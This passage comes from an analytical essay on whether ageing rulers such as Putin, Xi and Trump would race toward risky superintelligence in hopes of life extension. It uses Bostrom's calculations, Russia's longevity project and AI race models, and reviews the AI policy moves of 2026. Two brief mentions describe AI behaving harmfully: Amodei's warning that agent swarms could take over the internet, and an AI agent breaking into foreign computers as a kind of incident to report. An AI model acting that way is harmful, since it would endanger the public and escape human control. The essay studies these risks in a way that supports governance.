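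But the 80-year-old doesn't have to be unusually selfless to prefer waiting. At the start, each year of delay shortens his own expected life by about 33.3 years and raises humanity's chance of survival by about two percentage points. He should wait if he values everyone else's survival more than 33.3/0.02, or about 1,670, years of his own life. That is only slightly more than the 1,400 years he hopes to gain. A man who would give up his own chance of a very long life to save his grandchildren nearly meets this condition, even before he considers anyone else.

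Bostrom accepts that a grandparent might want a later launch for a grandchild's sake. He replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, who are closer to death, so concern for family might roughly cancel out across the population. This argument is fair for the population, but it doesn't apply to a single very old ruler, because his parents are dead and most of the people he loves are probably younger than he is.

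Concern for future people doesn't cancel out in this way, because people not yet born can't die during the delay. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work, and notes his 2003 argument that it could justify even very long delays if they made extinction less likely.

Concern for his legacy could make a leader more or less cautious. If he wants a place in history, he has a reason to avoid a catastrophe that would leave nobody to remember him. But he might also want to be the man who ended ageing, and he can be sure of that only if the launch happens while he is in charge.

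### Longer life without superintelligence

A leader has much less reason to hurry if ordinary medicine, or AI limited to biology, could keep him alive while safety research continues. Suppose such medicine cut a 71-year-old man's death rate from 2.5% to 0.25%. Under the simple rule, with a 20% risk, he would wait about 24 years before launching instead of under four months. If medicine cut his death rate to 1 in 1,400, a launch would offer him no extra years, and he would need some other reason to accept any risk.

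Expecting the treatment could be enough to make a leader willing to wait. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly postpone the launch for 50 years, because they would be no more likely to die during that delay than during a wait of less than ten years today.

He also models a sudden fall in mortality to 1 in 1,400 when superintelligence becomes possible. With a 3% discount rate, the best pause gets longer, but not dramatically, partly because safety progress is fastest early on. With a lower discount rate and a high initial risk, the best pause can become very long. His main results leave out such a fall in mortality because he doesn't estimate how likely it is. He defends the omission by arguing that large gains in life expectancy are unlikely to arrive quickly without superintelligence,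 since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach most of the world. This argument is weaker for a ruler, who needs only personal access to a treatment and may accept one that hasn't passed trials.

To make an ageing ruler less eager to race to develop AI, I would look first at ordinary research on ageing. It would give him some of the extra life he wants without risking other people's lives, although it would also keep him in power longer.

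### What a 97% risk means

Bostrom notes that the catastrophe risk in his test can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A 97% chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give each survivor 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous, and the gamble is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Jones likewise treats a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of the population, but he acknowledges that many people see a difference and would therefore accept less risk.

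A defender of the test can reply that it shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and that a higher life expectancy doesn't make a policy right. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and under his more complicated models, waiting is better in many cases where launching passes the simple test. Even so, launching can come out best in these models at risks that most people would probably refuse. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then under the undiscounted timing rule a person with 40 years left should wait about nine years and then launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone.

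The comparison with surgery also fails on consent. A heart patient risks his own life and can refuse the operation, while a ruler who launched a dangerous system would be deciding for billions of people, most of whom are younger than he is and would be better off waiting.

The test also treats death as the worst possible result. If failure could mean something bad enough to cancel out 1,400 good years, such as permanent captivity, the acceptable risk for a person with 40 years left would fall from 97% to 49%.

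Bostrom also argues that the old and sick are worse off than the young because they have so little time left, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch. He thinks the opposing view, that a person of 80 has already had a full life and a person of 20 has not, confuses age with the pain and frailty that usually come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study suggests that many very old people still value their time highly, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get more of it.

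Older people can also reject the gamble. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the working paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, and one of his concerns is that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Someone who thinks the risk is high and still falling can oppose a fast launch for his own sake as well as for others'.

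### Who gets the treatment

These calculations assume that a person who survives a successful launch will get the treatment. That is reasonable for a powerful ruler, but ordinary citizens have less reason to count on it. If a person with 40 years left has only a 10% chance of treatment after a success, he can expect 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176, more years if the launch succeeds. He should prefer launching over never launching at a risk of up to 77%. With a 1% chance of treatment, the limit is 25%.

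Access to treatment affects the timing even more. The 71-year-old man with a 2.5% death rate and certain access would wait less than four months for a system with a 20% risk to become safer, while a man of the same age with a 1% chance of treatment would wait almost 14 years. An old ruler sure of getting the treatment could therefore be in much more of a hurry than other old people, whose support for a fast launch might depend on whether they believed his promises to share it.

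The treatment might also take years to develop after the launch. An 80-year-old American man has about a 38% chance of living another ten years, so a ten-year lag would greatly reduce his chance of benefiting. But the lag wouldn't make him more willing to wait for the launch, because delaying the launch would delay the treatment too.

### When insecurity in office matters

If a leader could still get the life-extending treatment in retirement, the timing rule depends on his risk of death, not his risk of removal. A 45-year-old president with American death rates would wait about 11 years for a 20% risk to fall, whether his yearly chance of removal was 1% or 25%.

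The leader's job insecurity matters a great deal if only the person in power will get the treatment. Suppose he has a 25% chance of being removed each year and, if removed, would live another 34 years without treatment. Each year of delay would then carry a 25% chance of losing 1,400 years of life, so he would launch at once at any risk up to about 70%. Roughly the same would be true if everyone could get the treatment but his rivals would kill him when he lost power.

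A believable promise of safety and treatment in retirement would again make the leader willing to wait 11 years. An elected president could probably rely on such a promise. A dictator would have more trouble relying on it, because the rivals who made it would have little reason to keep it once he was out of power.

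## Rulers' interest in living longer and what AI could deliver

A ruler would accept more AI risk for the sake of a longer life only if he wants one, believes AI can provide it, and acts on that belief when making AI policy. There is good public evidence that Vladimir Putin wants to live longer, but hardly any evidence that he or any other ruler expects AI to help. Nobody has yet shown that such a hope has changed a government's AI policy.

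### What Putin and Xi said in Beijing

On 3 September 2025, a state television microphone picked up part of a conversation between Putin, Xi Jinping and Kim Jong-un as they walked to the viewing platform of a military parade in Beijing. AFP's *Open mic caught Xi, Putin discussing immortality* (2025) reports that Xi made a remark about being 70. His interpreter told Putin in Russian that people rarely used to live past that age, but now they say a 70-year-old is still a child. Putin answered, through an interpreter speaking Chinese, that with progress in biotechnology, doctors could keep transplanting organs, and people might get younger as they aged and even become immortal. Xi replied, in his own voice, that some predict people may live to 150 this century.

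The famous line about immortality is an interpreter's translation of Putin, whose own words are not clearly audible. AFP attributes the translation to Xi's interpreter, and a Reuters report in the Oman Observer, *Hot mic picks up Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and immortality* (2025), attributes it to Putin's, but the two accounts agree on the content. Putin confirmed the exchange to reporters that day. He said Xi had raised the subject, and claimed only that modern medicine, including organ replacement, gives people hope of a longer active life. Xi was passing on a prediction and didn't say whether he believed it.

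Reuters withdrew the footage and asked its clients to delete it after the Chinese broadcaster revoked the licence, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025).

### Russia's longevity programme

Putin's government already supported the work he was describing. In February 2024 he announced a national project called "New Health Preservation Technologies", which officials said would save 175,000 lives by 2030. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, reported that the project had three main lines of research: developing a gene therapy to slow the ageing of cells, 3D printing living tissue, and growing human organs inside miniature pigs. The scientists hope to replace human organs by 2030.

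Two people close to Putin lead the scientific side. Mikhail Kovalchuk, a physicist and old friend, heads the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre that also works on genetics. Maria Vorontsova, Putin's elder daughter, is an endocrinologist who oversees state genetics programmes. Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova chairs the project's committee, according to NovaMedica (2025).

*Πούτιν*, in the Cypriot newspaper Philenews, describes a two-stage plan that Vorontsova set out in October 2026. First, people would reach 85 or 90 through healthy habits from childhood, good diet and regular check-ups. The second stage is to "cheat God or nature" by going beyond the body's biological limits, though she admitted that progress on this has been limited. Putin's official targets are more ordinary, with average life expectancy rising from 74.2 years now to 78 in 2030 and 81 in 2036.

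In the newest part of the work, the Kurchatov Institute and a Moscow surgery centre have created a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates, as Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026) reported on 10 November. Kovalchuk said the institute's breeding facilities hold more than 7,000 monkeys, and scientists are examining the blood vessels, brains and other organs of animals aged from 18 to over 30. This research may teach them a good deal about ageing, but it is still far from producing a treatment.

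### What the $26 billion pays for

The Wall Street Journal called the project a $26 billion longevity initiative, but that figure is probably misleading. *Бюджет для граждан* (2024) ("Budget for Citizens"), which Romanov, Bagdasaryan, Kuliev and colleagues compiled for Russia's Finance Ministry, gives the planned federal spending in billions of roubles.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
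| New Health Preservation Technologies | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Long and Active Life | 369.6 | 284.2 | 284.7 |
| National defence | 13,087 | 12,814 | 13,078 |

The health technologies project would get about $174 million over three years at the exchange rates assumed in the same plan. A separate national project, "Long and Active Life", would get about $9.4 billion. Philenews reports that Russia plans to invest more than 2 trillion roubles in the two projects together. That equals $26 billion at 77 roubles to the dollar, so the famous figure is most likely the total for both. If Russia divided the 2 trillion in the same proportions as in the table, the health technologies project would get less than half a billion dollars.

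Much of even this smaller sum would go to things other than ageing. A Russian summary of the project's aims, *Национальный проект «Новые технологии сбережения здоровья»*, lists five parts, one of which is about longevity. That part is meant to introduce five technologies for active old age and for preventing cells from ageing. The other parts include trials of drugs for cancer and heart disease and a drive to make 90% of essential medicines in Russia, which appeals to a country under sanctions.

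The project also started slowly. By 1 April 2025, the government had spent 3.8% of that year's allocation, compared with 22.9% for all national projects, according to TASS's *Expenditures on National Projects in Russia total $15.9 bln* (2025). Based on the planned figures, the 3.8% comes to about 217 million roubles, or $2.5 million.

These numbers come from a plan made in 2024, and later budgets may be larger. Russia also funds some related work elsewhere. When the United States sanctioned Vorontsova in 2022, it said she led genetics programmes that had received billions of dollars from the Kremlin and that Putin supervised personally. But for 2025, the plan gave defence about 2,300 times as much as the project, so it doesn't look like the budget of a ruler who would pay almost anything for more years of life.

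### Results so far

Russian scientists say they have printed human cartilage and a mouse's thyroid gland. In 2023, surgeons at a Moscow military hospital printed skin directly onto a patient's wound. But the programme has published little peer-reviewed research in major international journals, unlike the ageing research funded by American technology billionaires. Alexander Ostrovsky, who founded the company behind Russia's early bioprinting, told the Wall Street Journal that without publications "there are no real results", and that scientists are probably telling Putin what he wants to hear to get money. Ostrovsky has reason to be bitter, since he left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and sold his business, but the publication record can be checked independently.

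The way the project began also gives some reason for doubt. Meduza's *Who wants to live forever?* (2024), an investigation with Radio Free Europe's Russian unit Systema, describes a letter in which the Health Ministry asked research institutes to submit proposals on ageing almost immediately. A doctor at one national centre said such projects normally follow meetings of specialists and some public discussion. Other researchers thought officials had received an order from above and were rushing to carry it out.

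Conzett (2026), in *Putin will 150 Jahre alt werden*, reports that some specialists also doubt that spectacular research is the best way to lengthen Russian lives. Russian men have a life expectancy of about 68, compared with 76 in the United States and over 80 in much of western Europe. People in those countries live longer with existing medicine, so Russia could probably gain several years without any discovery about ageing.

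### Whose idea it was

Putin's interest in living longer seems to be real and fairly long-standing. In 2018 he urged the Austrian chancellor to try a freezing chamber that he used regularly himself. He gave a high state award to Vladimir Khavinson, a gerontologist who promoted anti-ageing treatments made from calf tissue. During the Covid pandemic, Putin made visitors isolate for long periods before meeting him.

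It is less clear that Putin demanded the national project. A source close to the Kremlin told Meduza that Kovalchuk, who was "obsessed with immortality", had brought him the idea, and two other sources said Kovalchuk had probably lobbied for it. The sources are anonymous, so we can't test their accounts, but the explanation is plausible because Kovalchuk's institute benefits from such work.

The people around Putin also have their own reasons to want him to live. As the research on sick leaders suggested, supporters who expect to lose their place under a successor gain a lot from the ruler's survival. Khavinson said openly that he wanted to prolong the life of a leader whose departure would throw Russia into crisis. Most of Putin's closest allies are also in their seventies, so they may want the treatments for themselves. Talk of living to 150 might also help Putin politically, since supporters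 who think he will be around for decades have less reason to look for a new patron. That is a guess, but it means a ruler's public enthusiasm for longevity doesn't always reflect his private hopes.

### Other rulers

The only public evidence of Xi's interest in living longer is a few remarks at a parade. According to The New York Times' *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*, he and Putin have both suggested they may want to stay in power for years. But a leader could want another ten years in office without expecting to live to 150. Kim was smiling as they talked, though it was unclear whether anyone was translating for him.

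Russian rulers have taken an interest in longevity before. In the 1930s, Stalin praised the work of Oleksandr Bogomolets, a physician who claimed people could live to 150. Bogomolets died at 65 and Stalin at 74, Putin's current age.

We can't conclude much from other leaders' silence. Xi's remarks became public only because a microphone was on, so other leaders may have had similar conversations that nobody heard. But nearly everyone would like to live longer in good health. The important question for AI is whether a ruler would run large risks to do so, and we can learn almost nothing about that from a friendly conversation about organ transplants.

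### Could a treatment arrive in time?

Putin would have to live another 76 years to reach 150. To have an even chance of getting there, he would need a yearly death rate of about 0.9% throughout. That is roughly the rate for an American man of 57. The rate for an American man of 74 is above 3% and doubles about every eight years. Doctors would have to reduce his risk by more than two-thirds and then stop it from rising.

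New organs alone are unlikely to make anyone immortal. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) points out that ageing affects the whole body, so repeatedly replacing a liver probably won't help much. Suppose, very generously, that transplants prevented half of all deaths at every age. Because death rates double with every eight years or so of age, a man of 74 would have the same risk of dying as a man of 66 has now. His life expectancy would rise from about 12 more years to about 17, a worthwhile gain.

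A drug that slowed ageing itself might do more, but a typical drug takes more than a decade to design, test and approve, according to proto.life's *Alex Zhavoronkov* (2022). The article profiles the founder of Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to look for new medicines and ways to extend life. Golikova promised in 2025 that Russia would start producing an anti-ageing drug between 2028 and 2030, which would be unusually fast.

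AI can shorten some of this. Chemists often spend several years improving a molecule before anyone tests it in people, and proto.life reports that AI can speed up parts of the process enormously. Suppose a drug would normally need four years of laboratory work and eight years of trials, and AI reduced the laboratory work to almost nothing. A man of 74 would still have to wait eight years for the drug, but at American death rates his chance of being alive when it was approved would rise from about 50% to about 70%.

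Trials of a drug against ageing are hard to speed up, because researchers have to see whether people who take it live longer. If a drug lowered the death rate by a fifth, and a trial compared two groups of 1,000 men aged 70, we would expect about 23 deaths without the drug and 18 with it after one year. That difference could easily be due to chance. After five years, the numbers would be about 130 and 105, but the margin of error on that difference of about 25 deaths would still be about 28. Researchers could recruit many more people, or measure signs of ageing in the blood instead of counting deaths, though a drug might improve those signs without lengthening anyone's life. According to Vorontsova, another obstacle is that medicine doesn't yet recognise ageing as a disease, so there is no clear diagnosis for a trial to use.

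A ruler who took an experimental treatment without waiting for approval would be gambling with his own life. Alexander Bogdanov, a Soviet scientist who believed that blood transfusions could rejuvenate people, tried them on himself in the 1920s and died as a result.

All this applies to AI as a tool for ordinary drug research. A superintelligence might find much faster methods, as Bostrom's calculations assume, but no trial supports that assumption.

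### Does anyone in power connect AI with a longer life?

Neither Putin nor Xi mentioned AI in the audible part of their Beijing conversation, and AI doesn't appear in the published aims of Russia's project. Russian laboratories may well use AI, for instance to estimate a person's biological age from blood tests and other measurements. But a government can buy that kind of software without trying to build the most powerful AI system.

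Putin and Xi signed more than 20 agreements on that trip, on subjects from energy to a gas pipeline, and some of them covered AI. Nothing in the reports connects the AI agreements to the talk of immortality, and two leaders who meet for several days will discuss many things.

The connection is closer in Silicon Valley. Sam Altman, who makes decisions about frontier AI as head of OpenAI, also funds research on ageing, as do Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel. This doesn't show that Altman's interest in longevity leads him to develop AI faster. He could be interested in both for separate reasons, and he has plenty of commercial reasons to move fast.

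The first of the three claims, that rulers want to live longer, is well supported for Putin, weakly supported for Xi, and mostly a reasonable guess for others. The second, that they believe AI will let them, has almost no direct support, but it could quickly become true. Kovalchuk seems to have needed only Putin's trust to turn an old fascination into a national project. An adviser with the same access could present AI as the way to a longer life, whether or not the science was ready.

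There is no good evidence yet for the third claim, that such a belief affects AI policy. Putin's record is a reason to be cautious about inferring it from the first. A source close to Gero, a longevity company that moved abroad, told Meduza that before the full-scale war, Russia had every chance of making significant progress in ageing research. The invasion then drove scientists out and cut the country off from Western research. Putin may not have expected these effects when he ordered the invasion, but he has continued the war for years since, so if he wants a longer life, he evidently puts some other goals ahead of it.

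Putin's interest in longevity could even make him less inclined to race for AI. As the earlier calculations showed, a leader who expects ordinary medicine to keep him alive has less reason to rush a dangerous AI system. If Putin really believes that his scientists will be able to replace his organs by 2030, he can wait for safer AI, though he might change his mind if they miss that date.

The third claim would have stronger evidence if records showed that a ruler asked what AI could do for his own health before he approved a faster or riskier AI programme, or that officials used the hope of better health to win his support. A sudden change in AI policy after a serious diagnosis would also be suggestive, though outsiders would probably be the last to learn of the diagnosis.

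## From a leader's horizon to a national AI race

An 80-year-old president may have a personal reason to want powerful AI soon, but that reason will lead his country to race only if four things are true. He must expect the payoff while he can still enjoy it, have control over how fast AI develops, gain something from speed that most citizens don't, and be able to make powerful AI arrive enough sooner to matter. If any of these is false, the country may still race, but for reasons other than his time horizon.

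### Testing the four conditions

Donald Trump seems to think the benefits of AI have already begun. In November 2026 he told an Asia-Pacific summit that Americans had just invented "super intelligence", his name for AI, Interfax-Ukraine reported, citing Fox News. But the gains he described were prosperity and growth. A leader who wants national power or a place in history might get it quickly, while one who wants a longer life has to wait for the AI and then for a treatment. Drug trials alone could take longer than a man of 80 has left to live.

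Political leaders have less control over the pace of AI development than it seems, at least in the United States, where private companies build the most powerful systems. When several company leaders called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, told them to "go ahead" and stop pretending that they needed permission (WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)). A president can refuse to regulate AI and can keep advanced chips from rivals, but he can't order a breakthrough. Xi Jinping probably has more power over Chinese companies, though they are behind the American ones and the US government restricts their access to chips. Vladimir Putin has publicly shown the clearest interest of any ruler in living longer, but Russia isn't one of the "two AI superpowers", as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the United States and China.

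A leader could also gain from faster AI development in ways citizens wouldn't, through credit, power and perhaps early access to a treatment. The public seems to want slower development. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. (Its author credits an AI agent with finding the figure.) But citizens and presidents may disagree about speed because they disagree about the danger, rather than because they have different amounts of time left.

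The last condition, being able to change the arrival date, is easy to overlook. Suppose a company will launch a powerful system in a year even if the president does nothing, and the launch carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If his yearly chance of death is 5%, he has a 76% chance of being alive after a safe launch. Bringing the launch forward by six months would raise that chance to 78% if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. If the rush added more than two percentage points to the risk, his chance would be higher on the original schedule. Even a very old leader therefore gains little from speeding up the launch slightly.

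### Two models of the race

Economists have shown how rivals could end up racing without any help from an ageing leader. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries that are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the system is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each country, I the cost of launching and S the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The payoffs are

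- for launching first, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for coming second, SπV − (1 − π)D.

A catastrophe would hit both countries, so the term with D is the same in each line and cancels out. Each country therefore prefers to be first whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), whatever the value of D.

In an example with invented numbers, the winner takes everything, the prize is worth 20, launching costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each country 100. Launching first is then worth −14, and coming second is worth −20. A country would therefore launch even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5. If a catastrophe would cost each country 200 instead, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5, so a worse catastrophe widens it without deterring any country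 from launching.

Nuclear deterrence works the opposite way. A country that doesn't start a nuclear war can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war gives it more reason to hold back. In Tan's race, a country that doesn't launch is still exposed to its rival's launch, which is just as dangerous as its own.

The result depends heavily on that last assumption. Each country compares launching only with being beaten, not with neither side launching for a few years. Tan defends this by saying the model describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which looked at the stage before a race begins and found that both sides could stably cooperate if the harm from a catastrophe outweighed the advantage of being first. So the main question is whether the United States and China can still choose not to race, and Tan's algebra can't settle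 that.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (not the researcher of the same surname who studied sick leaders), Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies instead of countries. Each company divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of companies, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

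Their reason for racing at a loss is much like Tan's. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one company can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Tan, by contrast, thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He would instead make companies forfeit a deposit if they launch an uncertified system, or make the winner share the prize.

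### Where a leader's horizon would enter

Neither model is about leaders' ages. Tan assumes that a catastrophe would be equally bad for both sides and leaves unequal losses to later work. A man of 80 has fewer years to lose in a catastrophe than a man of 40, but his smaller loss would count equally against both of his options and so cancel out. If D were 50 for him instead of 100, launching would be worth −4 and coming second −10, so the gap would still be 6.

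A leader's horizon could change how much the prize is worth to him. If he will live or rule long enough to enjoy only half of it, it is worth 10 to him. With the original D of 100, launching is then worth −22 and coming second −20, so he lets the rival go first. A short horizon therefore makes him less eager to race, unless winning also brings him something he can enjoy soon. For example, if only the winning country's leader would receive a treatment, and it was worth 20 to him, launching would be worth −6 and he would again choose to race.

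The size of the catastrophe, D, does matter when a leader thinks his own country's AI is safer than the rival's. This gives him an extra reason to be first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. If a leader gives his own system an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's a 60% chance, the premium is 20 when D is 100 but only 10 when D is 50. The leader with more years to lose would therefore be more eager to race.

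Age could make a leader more reckless in an earlier model by one of the same researchers, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In it, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and the least restricted version determines the risk for everyone. A player that is stricter than its loosest rival makes nobody safer and loses its chance of winning, so all players end up with the same restrictions. How loose those restrictions are depends only on the player who values winning most relative to survival. In a race between two rivals, if that player came to value winning half as much as survival, rather than a tenth as much, the incentive to loosen restrictions would more than quadruple under Polborn's formula.

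One old leader could therefore set the pace for much younger rivals, if old age has reduced his potential losses more than his potential gains. But his values may matter more than his age. Polborn cites the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk igniting the atmosphere. Compton was hardly any older when he later accepted a risk of up to three in a million.

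Polborn also found that a race can be most dangerous with two rivals, because with more players a small lead is less likely to decide who wins. But his later work with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda found that more competitors make the race riskier. In the newer model, competitors must divert limited resources to safety, while in the older one restraint doesn't directly use up resources. It is therefore unclear in theory whether a race between two superpowers is better or worse than one among several.

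Leaders with long horizons could end up in a disastrous race too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can stop at any time but can't restart. If each sees at once when the other stops, the technology advances only up to a limit. That limit comes no later than the point where further progress would raise future profits by a smaller percentage than the risk it adds of losing them all. If another month would raise profits by 2% and add a 1% risk of disaster, a developer who ignores the rival's response will continue. The discount rate doesn't affect this choice, because impatience shrinks the gain and the loss equally.

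The limit disappears if the developers learn of a stop slowly enough, or if each doubts that the other will ever stop. They may then race until disaster, even though both would prefer to stop together. Two young, patient presidents who distrusted each other could be in the same position.

### An agreed five-year delay

A leader's personal time horizon matters most when two countries could agree to wait. Suppose launching AI now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and an agreed five-year delay would reduce it to 12.1%. Launching now gives a leader an 80% chance of seeing a safe launch. With the delay, the leader has to survive both the wait and the launch. The chance of that is 87% (0.9975^5 × 0.879) for someone with a yearly death rate of 0.25%, and 68% (0.95^5 × 0.879) for someone with a rate of 5%.

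| Yearly death rate | Launch now | Launch in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 80% | 87% |
| 5% | 80% | 68% |

The first person gains seven percentage points by waiting, and the second loses twelve. Waiting stops helping at a death rate of about 1.9%, which American men reach in their mid-sixties.

Better safety research couldn't persuade the second person to accept a five-year pause. Even if the pause removed the risk completely, he would have only a 77% chance of living to see the launch. But a one-year pause that reduced the risk from 20% to 15% would raise his chance of living through the launch from 80% to 81%. A negotiator dealing with an old leader might therefore do better to propose a short, intensive pause with an option to renew it than a long one.

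Beliefs about the risk can matter more than age. If the risk starts at 1% and falls at the same rate, even the person with a death rate of 0.25% does slightly worse by waiting. That person prefers the five-year delay only if the risk starts above about 3%, while the person with a 5% death rate prefers it only above about 43%. Their ages therefore lead them to disagree only if both think the starting risk is between those figures. A president who sees no real risk of catastrophe would refuse the delay at any age.

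The example also assumes that the agreement holds. A leader with two years left in office can't promise five years of restraint on his own, because his successor would have to keep most of the promise. A rival has reason to doubt such a deal even if the leader is sincere.

### When the disaster would come during the leader's term

Very powerful AI differs from the badly built dam in the earlier example if its benefits and its danger arrive together. In that case, it could kill a leader who lives long enough to use it, even after he has retired.

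Forecasts from 2026 vary too much to show whether today's leaders will live to see artificial general intelligence (AGI). In July, the forecasting site Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute's June survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, used a more demanding definition of AGI and asked when it would arrive, assuming it does so this century. The median answers were 2047 for forecasters with strong records and 2050 for experts. The table compares these dates with the chance that an American man of Xi's or Trump's age would still be alive.

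| Forecast | Date | Man now 73 | Man now 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | 95% | 90% |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | 80% | 63% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 2047 to 2050 | Under 20% | Under 5% |

Trump's term ends in January 2029, five months after the earliest of these dates. Xi faces no term limit. If the earliest date is right and a disaster follows at once, both men will probably be alive and in power, so neither can ignore the danger on the grounds that he will be gone by then. Some warnings are more immediate. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in September that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents capable of taking over the internet.

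If the forecasts of a mid-century launch are right, Trump will probably not live to see either the cure or the catastrophe. He would have almost no personal stake in the launch itself, and his only reasons to care about the pace of AI development would be his legacy, his family and the politics of the next two years.

A leader with a short horizon could still overlook part of the danger. A system might work well for ten years before it fails, or a president might abolish safety rules today that would not have mattered until 2035. The harm would then come well after the gains, so the case would be closer to the dam than to the simultaneous launch.

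### When a rival makes the cure

A leader who wants to live longer may not need his own country to win. The first country to develop a treatment might sell it abroad, or give it to foreign leaders as a favour. Suppose a leader is sure of getting a treatment that his own country develops, and has a 90% chance of getting one that a rival develops. If each country is equally likely to be first, he has a 95% chance of access. Raising his country's chance of winning to 70% would increase his chance of access only to 97%. If he is 80, he would gain more from getting the treatment a year earlier, because a man of that age has more than a 5% chance of dying within a year.

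Such a leader should want progress no matter who makes it. He might let a rival buy advanced chips, share medical data with it and encourage scientists to work together, as long as this didn't make a catastrophe much more likely. In Tan's model, a treatment that reaches both leaders, like the shared catastrophe, doesn't affect how much better it is to finish first than second, so it is no longer a reason to beat the rival, though it is still a reason to want an early launch.

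The conclusion changes if the leader expects the rival to withhold the treatment. If he had only a 10% chance of getting it from a victorious rival, then raising his country's chance of winning from 50% to 70% would raise his chance of access from 55% to 73%. He would also fear defeat if the winner might remove him from power or kill him. A believable promise to share medicine could therefore make a race that is partly about longevity less intense, but it would not reassure a leader who wants military superiority.

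### What governments did in 2026

In September, Amodei called for companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep the United States ahead of China. He called the warnings a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson likewise told CNN that the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate.

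Two weeks later, Trump accepted a much weaker restraint. On 29 September, he and six technology executives signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Trump and Xi also agreed in Beijing in May to start a government dialogue on AI (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments said they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold the next round of talks in November (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*).

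The incident channel is unlikely to slow either country down. Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or an accidental cyberattack that shuts a hospital. They said both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. A warning about a past accident could prevent a crisis, but Beijing wouldn't learn from it that an American company had stopped training a dangerous system, the kind of news Fudenberg and Koh's developers need before they can stop.

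Events since October have followed the same pattern. Washington tightened its restrictions on AI technology for China in November, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said the two leaders agreed at that meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Xi said AI had to stay under human control. In his summit speech, Trump acknowledged some dangers and called for care but rejected any international regulation that might hold the technology back.

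### Horizons, rivalry, money and ideology

Rivalry explains most of this conduct. Trump and Johnson gave it as their reason, and it fits the chip restrictions, which would make little sense for a leader who wanted a cure as soon as possible from anyone. It is also compatible with the talks, since rivals can compete for the lead and still want to avoid an accidental cyberattack. The stated reason may not be the whole reason, because a politician can say publicly that he wants to beat China but could hardly admit that he wants to extend his own life.

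Johnson is 54 and was facing an election within weeks. If he and Trump took the same position, old age and a final term can't have been necessary for it. Presidents of similar age have also chosen different policies. Joe Biden was 80 when he signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump was 78 when he revoked it in January 2025. They had about the same number of years left, so something else must account for most of the difference.

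Money explains some of the opposition to regulation. Trump argued that strong rules would bankrupt AI companies, and few presidents would want to damage a booming industry. But the restrictions on chips did cost American companies sales in China. Financial risk can also be a reason to slow down. Sacks suggested this when he accused AI executives of fearing lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack.

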